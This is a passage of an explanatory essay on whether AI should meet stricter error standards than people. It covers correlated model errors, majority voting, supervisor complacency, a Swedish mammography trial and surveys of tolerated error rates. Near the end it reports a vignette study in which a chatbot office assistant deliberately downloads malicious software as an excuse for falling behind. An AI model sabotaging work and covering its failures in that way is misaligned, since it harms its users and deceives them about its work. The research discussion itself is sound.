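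Their claim that people are no better than AI doesn't carry over from one job to another, because someone has to measure it for each. The British Psychological Society makes a similar point about a study whose researchers argued against holding "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms to higher standards of transparency than people. The society comments that the words "yet more accurate" matter and need clear evidence in fields such as hiring and healthcare.

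Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument about unexplainable networks matters little for how many errors to allow, because a hospital can count a network's errors without knowing what it "believes". Their argument about control matters more for blame. A developer who learns of a fault can often correct it in every copy of a system, which no manager can do with a team of clerks, so the developer has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place.

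Judging an AI's performance by the human standard also doesn't require treating the AI as a colleague who shares the blame. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard of explanation when public agencies use AI. One advantage it mentions is that the agency stays fully responsible for the decision, however it was made.

Hill's test poses the most difficulty for anyone who wants to settle the question by comparing error rates. Suppose a nurse and an AI system each give the wrong dose once in a thousand prescriptions. The nurse's errors are mostly ones that pharmacists know to look for, such as a misplaced decimal point. If nobody knows yet what the system's errors look like, Hill's reasoning would justify checking it more strictly than the nurse. The same reasoning would justify stricter checks on a nurse whose errors were just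 as unfamiliar.

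## Whether equal error rates mean equal danger

A nurse and an AI system that give the wrong dose equally often may not be equally safe. Safety also depends on which prescriptions they get wrong, whether a second check would fail on the same ones, how far off the doses are, and whether anyone notices in time. These factors, which an error rate doesn't measure, could make either the nurse or the system safer.

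### Errors in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders describe AI's errors as scattered and confident, so people wouldn't know where to look for them. Exam results support this only in part. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models more than 4,000 questions from medical, English and college-entrance exams. The difficulty of each question for real students was already known. It correlated only weakly with difficulty for the models, at between 0.13 and 0.39.

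Most of the mismatch came from hard questions that the models found easy. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Models rarely failed questions that students found easy. In the students' easiest third, the share of questions that most models failed ranged from 0% to 1.3%, depending on the exam. A single model may fail more than that, and developers train models on exam-like questions, so failures on easy tasks could be more common in everyday work.

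AI models fail some word puzzles that most people solve. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while the models missed them over 92% of the time. These were the worst cases, and they depend on single letters, as does counting the b's in "blueberry". In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. People's sense of what is difficult is therefore a rough guide to where AI will fail, and a poor one for certain tasks.

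A rough guide can do harm if people rely on it to decide what to delegate. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong predicted its performance elsewhere. When the stakes of a mistake were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them with questions they got wrong. GPT-4 is old now, but a test score is still an average over the test's questions, and the error rate users get depends on which questions they hand over.

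Seeing an AI make a few strange errors, such as failing at easy tasks, may not make people more careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents to 21 as the number of errors rose from one to five. But people who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

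### Three checkers, one mistake

When organisations can't predict errors, they often have several people check the same case. Suppose three checkers each get 1% of cases wrong, independently of one another, and decide by majority. The majority is wrong if two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

Now suppose half of each checker's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong. The vote is then unanimous and wrong in 0.5% of all cases. The other errors are still independent, and they produce a wrong majority in only about 3 × 0.005², or 0.008%, of cases. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.5% of the time.

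| Share of each checker's errors that all three make | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
| All | 1% |

Each checker is right 99% of the time in every row. When the checkers share a tenth of their errors, the majority is wrong four times as often as when their errors are independent.

More checkers would eliminate the independent errors but not the shared ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

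Researchers often summarise the loss as an effective number of voters,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the actual number and *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns competition mathematics, gives the example of one model attempting a problem eight times. If *ρ* is 0.3, the eight attempts count as only 2.6 votes, and a million attempts would count as 3.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy each time didn't solve the problem. (The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, so it doesn't give the majority's error rate directly.)

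Shared errors matter even when decisions aren't combined by a vote. A thousand offices might each decide one case a day, with an error rate of 1%. If their clerks err independently, the offices make about ten errors on a typical day. If all the offices use one model and receive similar cases, they could make no errors for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but correcting 1,000 errors at once is much harder than correcting ten a day. Driverless cars that run the same software have this problem too.

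If one office wrongly refuses someone, that person also loses the chance of a different answer elsewhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a job market in which each firm ranks applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of these exclusions were presumably not errors, because good human recruiters would also have rejected the weak candidates.

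### How often models make the same mistakes

Measurements suggest that leading models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them, so a careful user who consults three of them may catch fewer errors than hoped. Some of the headline figures exaggerate this overlap.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found still more agreement among 15 models on 305 legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on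 average.

Models may choose the same wrong answer because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and tempting options attract people too. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement was about 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Much of the raw agreement therefore comes from the questions, and choosing dissimilar models can roughly halve the rest.

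Shared errors make a check less reliable, whatever causes them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3%. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent checkers would. On 300 pairs about safety from another set, the models averaged 71% and their majority got only 68%.

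Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong about a pair, three good checkers will all appear to fail on it. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten checkers made from five weaker models, each with two styles of prompt. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among these checkers' errors. This result is less reassuring for models that disagree with the key only 8% of the time, because a few bad labels would make up a large part of their apparent errors.

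Even the correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

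There were fewer law questions that all 15 models got wrong. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the law questions, but it is difficult to know which one. A majority vote got 84.3% right, which was better than the average model (about 75%) but worse than the best one (90.5%).

Copies of one model are even worse at catching one another's errors than different models are. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) used a cooperative card game in which three copies of a model each had to understand a teammate. Some teammates were hard for any model to understand, which alone made joint errors 4 to 11 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. Using copies of the same model increased joint errors further, and using different models removes only that further increase.

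It is harder to establish whether people share fewer errors than models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three older models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1–0.3 in earlier research on people. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this definition, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Thousands of copies of a model plausibly fail together more than thousands of clerks do, but a fair test would give people and models the same questions and measure their errors in the same way.

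### How much harm each error does

Two systems that each get one dose in a thousand wrong are not equally dangerous if one is typically off by 10 percent and the other by a factor of ten. Weighting each error by the harm it does would account for this difference, but someone would have to decide what counts as harm.

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked people to rate a simulated AI that marked everyone it detected near railway tracks. The position of those people relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger. Müller concludes that people may evaluate more than the task the AI was given. Doing so is a mistake if the purpose is to measure how accurately the AI detects people, but a railway deciding whether to run trains with it needs to know whether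 the people it misses are on the platform or on the rails.

The harm also determines how checkers should vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to choose how many should have to agree when wrongly accepting something does more harm than wrongly rejecting it, or less. Suppose the three checkers are looking for fraudulent payments, and any one of them can block a payment. If their errors are independent, they miss one fraud in a million and block 3% of honest payments. If they share half their errors, they block 2% of honest payments but miss one fraud in 200, which is 5,000 times as many as a bank would expect if it assumed independence.

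### Why supervisors stop looking

Two systems with the same error rate can be unequally dangerous, because an error caught in time may do no harm and supervisors may catch more of one system's errors than the other's. One reason AI errors get past supervisors is that AI gives poor warning of them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam in which some problems contained a misleading detail. The misleading details hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated as easy, which a supervisor would have been least inclined to check.

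People are also bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people detect more failures when a system is less reliable, though still fewer than when they do the work by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people can't sustain effective attention for hours, and that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes theories in which people weigh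 the value of information against the effort of getting it. On those theories, people may check a system that is nearly always right less often because checking has a low expected value, rather than because they are lazy.

A reliable system is not more dangerous just because people miss a larger share of its errors. By Wolfe's figures, people looking at 1,000 pictures would miss 35 tools if half the pictures contained one, but only 3 if one in a hundred did. The share they miss rises about fourfold, but the number of tools falls fiftyfold. Likewise, suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of cases go wrong. If engineers reduce the system's error rate to 1%, the result is no worse even if the supervisor catches none of the errors.

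The better the supervisor was at catching errors, the smaller the decline needed to cancel out the system's improvement. If the supervisor had been catching 95% of the errors, only 0.25% of cases would have gone wrong. After the improvement, the supervisor would have to catch at least 75% to match that. Anyone who claims that a system is safe because a person watches it should therefore measure what share of errors that person catches at the system's actual error rate.

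Supervisors can also adopt the machine's errors. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%. They could evidently read most such scans correctly, so the bad advice must have caused many of their errors.

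### Judging the person and the machine together

Some researchers reply that it makes little sense to ask whether the AI is as safe as the person if the two will work together. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument about laboratory safety. The makers of a benchmark had concluded that AI models were unsafe for laboratories, partly because none of them identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour answers that a hazard gets through only if both the researcher and the AI miss it. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, together they miss

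0.2 × 0.3 = 6%,

compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher who spots only half, the AI reduces the misses from 50% to 15%. Radpour expects the two to fail differently, because a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency.

The multiplication assumes independent errors, and Radpour doesn't measure whether they are. The possible results cover a wide range:

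| How the researcher and the AI fail | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| The AI spots everything the researcher misses | 0% |
| Independently | 6% |
| The AI misses everything the researcher misses | 20% |
| The researcher stops looking and relies on the AI | 30% |

In the last case the laboratory would be better off without the AI. Radpour concedes that uncritical deference is the most dangerous situation, but holds that the errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were only getting advice, and many of them made errors by following it. Radpour also regards a false alarm as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard. That is right for a single alarm, but people may start to ignore a system that raises too many.

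### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can settle what the multiplication can't, because it measures how the people and the machine perform together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial with 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk and supported the radiologists' decisions. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

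| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded.

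The significant rise in detection came mostly from finding extra cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The detection share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the ones found later, so with AI it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the later cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share would still have risen to 78%. Finding the extra cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them. The panel thinks they probably would have, because most were invasive, though still small and not yet in the lymph nodes.

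The trial also reported the severity of cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI group had 75 invasive cancers and 38 in the larger size categories, compared with 89 and 48 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only, but there is no sign that the AI group achieved its better average by missing more dangerous cancers.

Radiologists also had 44% less reading work. The trial shows that one way of organising the work did at least as well as another, which is the comparison a hospital has to make. The AI did not replace radiologists, and the trial doesn't show whether it reads mammograms better than they do.

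### When a worse system still helps

A system that is worse than a person can still improve that person's work. Let *h* be the share of hazards the person misses when working alone, *c* the share of those that the AI flags, and *a* the share of these flags that the person acts on. Let *d* be the share of the other hazards that the person would have caught alone but now misses by relying on the AI. The pair misses fewer hazards than the person alone if

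*h* × *c* × *a* > (1 − *h*) × *d*.

If a researcher misses 20% of hazards, the AI flags 70% of those and the researcher acts on 80% of the flags, the share of hazards caught rises by 11.2 percentage points. Reliance on the AI would cancel this gain if it made the researcher miss 14% of the hazards they used to catch.

The AI's overall accuracy doesn't appear in the condition. Take 100 hazards, of which the researcher finds 80, and two possible assistants:

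| | Flags among the 80 | Flags among the other 20 | Total flagged | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 78 | 2 | 80 | 18 |
| Assistant B | 16 | 14 | 30 | 6 |

B scores very poorly on a benchmark but is a much better assistant than A, provided that the researcher acts on its flags and stays just as careful. A scores the same as the researcher but adds almost nothing to the researcher's work.

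Real systems can resemble A. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI for mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, no better than the old version's 45.0%. So the upgrade mainly improved the AI on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Still, 44.5% is a large share of the cancers that screening missed, even though some of them may have been too small to see at the time. A high score helps only if a radiologist agrees that something is there.

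Hossain and colleagues' results show both outcomes for a group of AI checkers. They combined six leading models with five much weaker ones, whose errors were largely different. On the safety pairs, where the leading models were often wrong, a majority vote of all eleven was right 71.3% of the time, against 68% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. With 300 pairs, that difference could be due to chance. On the other set, where those three were right more than 90% of the time, they scored 93.3% together, against 91.5% for all eleven.

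A hospital can preserve the difference between its radiologists' judgments and its AI's by keeping their initial readings separate. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. The radiologists couldn't rely on advice they hadn't seen, but two of them still had to read every scan, so the hospital gave up most of the time the AI could have saved.

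## Whether people are wrong to expect more of machines

Even if a trial shows that an AI arrangement works at least as well as the one it replaces, patients and staff may want more. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, surveyed random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. They described three medical tasks, stated how accurately people do them now, and asked how many mistakes respondents would allow an AI to make. For every task, both groups wanted the AI to be more accurate than people are.

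In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer.

| | The nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | The public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, out of 100 emergencies | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Referred, out of 100 patients who don't need it | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The top row shows the sensitivity, the share of people with a condition who test positive. The bottom row shows the specificity, the share of people without the condition who test negative. The nurse's sensitivity is 84%, but the specificity is only 34%, because 66 of the 100 patients who didn't need a referral got one.

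Perfect sensitivity is easy to achieve on its own. Arvidsson explains in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI declaring everyone sick would never miss a serious disease but would be useless.

### The price of missing nobody

Many medical tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a patient counts as ill. Lowering that threshold catches more of the ill and also raises more false alarms. How many more depends on how well the test separates the two groups. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width, the distance between their centres is

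separation = *z*(sensitivity) + *z*(specificity),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. The nurse's separation is 0.99 − 0.41 = 0.58. The physicians' limits of 95% and 50% need a separation of 1.64, almost three times as much.

Once the separation is fixed, the threshold determines how many people go to hospital for nothing:

| Emergencies caught | Needless referrals per 100, if the AI separates patients as well as the nurse | Needless referrals per 100, if it separates them as well as the physicians require |
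|---|---|---|
| 84% | 66 | 26 |
| 95% | 86 | 50 |
| 99% | 96 | 75 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 93 |

Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, but the pattern is general. The emergencies that are hardest to catch look most like harmless cases, so catching them means referring a great many harmless cases too. Under these assumptions, an AI that had to catch every emergency would have to refer everyone. By the rule of three, no number of tests could confirm that it missed none.

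Some patients would accept the extra referrals. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at the Stockholm hospital that ran the ScreenTrustCAD study. The women preferred a sensitive setting and would rather worry about a false alarm than have a cancer overlooked. But unnecessary examinations also take up staff time that other patients need.

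About 225 physicians and 155 members of the public answered the Swedish questionnaire, 45% and 31% of those who received it, so the results may not represent everyone. Arvidsson and colleagues compared the errors people would allow an AI with the errors nurses actually make. Someone who thinks missing 16 emergencies in 100 is unacceptable for anybody would therefore have given the same strict answers without holding a double standard.

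### A knee X-ray in Copenhagen

In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023), Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues report a poll of their radiology department. The department had just introduced an algorithm that looks for arthritis in knee X-rays, and it got the first patient wrong. The team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. In February 2022 they asked their colleagues what error rate they would accept at this task from radiologists and radiographers, and then from AI. The average answers from 44 staff were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

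In an earlier test, the algorithm's error rate was 13%, and human readers' rates were 10–14%. The algorithm made about twice as many errors as the staff would accept from AI, but its rate was within the range for trained people. Some of the human readers would also have exceeded the staff's limit for people.

The poll was small and informal. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. The radiologists were also setting a limit for themselves, and nobody recorded which answers came from radiologists and which from secretaries. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would have raised the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and narrowed the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

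### When patients know the error rate

Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, showed no such gap. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) had 181 people rank 13 hypothetical ways of having their eye scans read. The options differed in whether a person or an AI read the scan first, how often the result was wrong (5%, 10% or 20%), how quickly the result came, and whether a person, an AI or nobody checked it.

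The researchers calculated from the rankings how much each feature mattered. The error rate and the check each accounted for about 34% of the weight, speed for 21%, and the choice between a human and an AI first reader for only 11%. On average, the participants had no significant preference between the two readers, or between a human and an AI checker. The researchers gave the error rate for every option, so participants didn't have to guess whether AI would make more mistakes. However, the participants were self-selected. They were recruited through a charity's newsletter, and 193 of the 374 respondents didn't finish.

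When patients have to guess how accurate AI is, many seem to want proof. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, 55.5% of prostate cancer patients would trust AI more if it were shown to be more accurate than doctors, but only 31.8% would if it were shown to be equally accurate. Professionals can be strict too. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists wanted AI's error rate to match the best dermatologist's before anyone used it to support diagnoses.

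People's demands on AI also depend on what they use it for. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) found that 67% of 170 respondents considered accuracy very or extremely important in AI tools for work, compared with 33% for tools in private life. They didn't ask about human helpers, but the result suggests that people set their standards partly according to how much an error would matter.

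### After a mistake

People may react differently to a mistake they have seen than to an error rate on a questionnaire. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term in its title. Participants watched a statistical algorithm or a person forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, then chose which to rely on. Those who had seen the algorithm err were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

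In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found instead that people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. The results may differ because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm fail.

Newer experiments with AI show milder reactions than Dietvorst's. In one by Anthis and colleagues, people bid for the chance to use a diagram-drawing tool, and a correct diagram earned 50 cents. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is therefore worth about 45 cents per use, and one that succeeds half the time about 25 cents. Participants were wary of both, bidding 27 and 21 cents, but they bid only 6 cents less for the less reliable tool, though it was worth 20 cents less. Some of their wariness may have been about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions. They couldn't hire a person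 instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have forgiven a human more.

The kind of mistake also matters. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) were more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a hallucination or a biased answer. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by tutors they took to be human and five by AI tutors. Two students were tolerant for quite different reasons. One called an AI's mistake "expected" because AI doesn't remember much, and the other excused a human tutor with "We humans make mistakes."

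### Blaming one AI, or all of them

One AI's bad behaviour can damage the reputation of others. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot, that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In an experiment with 720 people, the story lowered opinions of both human and chatbot assistants, with no significant difference between the two.

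In another experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and every participant rated both "humans, in general" and "AIs, in general". This time participants still held the AI's misconduct against all AIs, but they didn't hold the person's misconduct against all humans. Even so, they judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human. The misconduct in the story was sabotage rather than an honest error, but Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier research on mistakes in government welfare programmes. In that research too, people generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one person's failure to other people.

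When an AI's decision harms someone, people put a lot of blame on its designers and users, according to three studies with 1,153 participants that Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) report in *Blaming Humans and Machines*. Unfair decisions increased the blame on designers in particular, and more harmful decisions increased the blame on users. Neither made much difference to the blame on the AI, which depended mainly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Simple explanations of the AI's decision didn't change how much participants blamed anyone, unless the explanations revealed obvious discrimination, which increased the blame on designers and users.

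### The average over many studies

With results pointing in different directions, an average over many studies is more informative than any one of them. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 comparisons between AI and people doing the same task, covering about 119,000 participants. They measured the difference in acceptance as

*d* = (average for AI − average for people) / standard deviation,

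and found an average of −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.08. That is a small aversion. If we picked one rating of an AI and one of a person at random, the AI's would be higher about 46% of the time.

Individual results varied widely around the average, from −2.04 (a very strong aversion to AI) to 1.53 (a very strong preference for it), and more than a quarter favoured AI. The aversion was smaller in more recent studies. It was also smaller when participants thought the AI was more capable than people, and larger when the AI acted by itself instead of giving advice.

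Surprisingly, acceptance was no higher in the comparisons where Li and colleagues classed the AI as reliable, with few errors. But the patients with macular disease cared about errors more than almost anything else, so this result doesn't mean that people ignore them. Li and colleagues could only sort whole studies into "reliable" and "not reliable", and such studies differ in many other ways. Most of the comparisons also concern willingness to use AI in general, so the average of −0.15 doesn't measure how many errors people tolerate.

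Another analysis, of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, explains some of the variation. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't require treating them as individuals. If either condition isn't met, they prefer a person. For example, many patients want a human doctor to look for skin cancer even if the AI is more accurate, because they feel a doctor will consider their own circumstances.

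### Bias or good judgment?

There is evidence that people sometimes demand more of AI than of humans, and this may be a bias. People forgive coworkers they know and like, but they have no such goodwill toward AI, which Lenskjold and colleagues call "the asocial guy in the room". People may also be used to human mistakes, or expect machines to be perfect.

People may have good reasons to expect more of machines. One system can repeat an error in every hospital that uses it, and different models often make the same mistakes. A new system may fail in ways that nobody knows about yet. A hospital can also refuse to buy a system until its developer has improved it, but it can't suspend all its nurses until they improve.

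The 16 Swedish women whom Viberg Johansson and colleagues interviewed offered both kinds of explanation. They accepted mistakes by radiologists much more readily than mistakes by AI, because to err is human. Most expected medical technology to make no errors, and asked why anyone would introduce it otherwise. Only two gave the argument about scale, saying that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. A few others thought it unrealistic to expect perfection from either. However, all 16 had been having mammograms in a programme they trusted.

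*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that people often say they doubt that algorithms learn from their mistakes. That doubt is usually correct for medical devices. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that most approved devices are locked, so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. A new radiologist will probably make fewer mistakes by day 100. It is reasonable to forgive an early mistake more easily when it comes from someone who is likely to improve.

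### Findings that separate the two

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a test. People might mark down an algorithm's work because they believe algorithms are less able, or because they dislike relying on them. In a simplified version of the model, a person who sees an answer estimates its quality as

*w* × (how good the answer looks) + (1 − *w*) × (how good such sources usually are),

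and approves it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The weight *w* is larger when the answer is easier to check. A belief about ability affects the estimate, whereas a dislike of algorithms raises the threshold.

Suppose someone expects economists' answers to rate 7 out of 10 and chatbots' to rate 5, and approves anything above 7. They then see an answer that looks like an 8. If it is hard to check, so that the weight *w* on how it looks is 0.5, they estimate 7.5 if it came from an economist and 6.5 if it came from a chatbot, and reject only the chatbot's. If it is easy to check and *w* is 0.9, the estimates are 7.9 and 7.7, and they approve both. But someone who dislikes chatbots enough to demand an 8 from them would reject the chatbot's answer in both cases. So a gap in approval comes from beliefs if better information removes it, and from dislike if it doesn't.

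Participants in Antoniou's own experiment judged answers to economic questions about equally well whether they thought economists or chatbots had written them, so there was no gap to explain. The test still helps sort other findings. The patients with macular disease knew the error rates and had no preference for human readers, which suggests that similar patients who distrust AI mainly doubt its accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues provide the best evidence of bias, because some of their participants still preferred the human forecaster after seeing the algorithm do better. Ignorance of the algorithm's record can't explain that preference, and neither can concern about errors at scale, because the participants were choosing a forecaster only for themselves.

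The idea that people are disappointed because they expect machines to be perfect has less support. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 36% of respondents thought AI would make fewer errors than doctors, 29% thought it would make more, and 35% were undecided. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research that distinguished high expectations of automation from the belief that it works either perfectly or not at all, and found that only the latter predicted a loss of trust after an error. That belief makes sense for a calculator, because one wrong sum reveals a fault that will probably recur, but it makes little sense for a scan reader known to be wrong in 13% of cases.

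Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, directly tested the effect of familiarity. In one experiment, 594 Americans read about a college that wanted to identify applicants who would fail to graduate. Either an admissions officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 such students. Some participants read that officers had done this work for ten years, that most colleges used them and that the system depended on them. Others read the same about algorithms. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious and worrying the mistake was.

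| Usual method | Officer's mistake | Algorithm's mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 |

The mistake was identical in all four cases, but the difference between ratings of the officer and the algorithm fell by more than half when algorithms were the usual method. This was mostly because people rated the officer more harshly, as they became only slightly more lenient towards the algorithm. When Tariq and colleagues asked which method colleges should use in future, participants who thought of algorithms as normal could be biased against a human who had erred.

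This looks like a bias towards whatever is customary, but people may still have a good reason for it. They have had time to see the worst failures of a method that most colleges have used for ten years, but not those of a new one. A better test would describe two methods with equally long and well-documented records, only one of which is customary. Researchers could test the argument about scale by asking people what error rate they would accept from an AI in one clinic and from the same AI in every clinic in the country. People who care about scale should accept a lower rate in the second case.

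Generalising from one AI to others can also be reasonable or biased. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour on a scan, patients elsewhere have good reason to worry about other copies of it, some reason to worry about rival products, and hardly any reason to trust their satnav less.

### A target or a condition

Whether the Swedish respondents are wrong depends partly on how they want their limits to be used. Suppose an AI refers 90 of 100 emergencies and 50 of 100 patients who don't need it. It does better than the nurse on both counts, but falls short of the physicians' limit of 95 and the public's limit of 100. A hospital that rejects it for that reason will keep missing 16 emergencies in 100 instead of 10. Arvidsson and colleagues themselves write in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* that users needn't always demand that AI outperform people, because even modest accuracy can save work and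 give more patients access to care.

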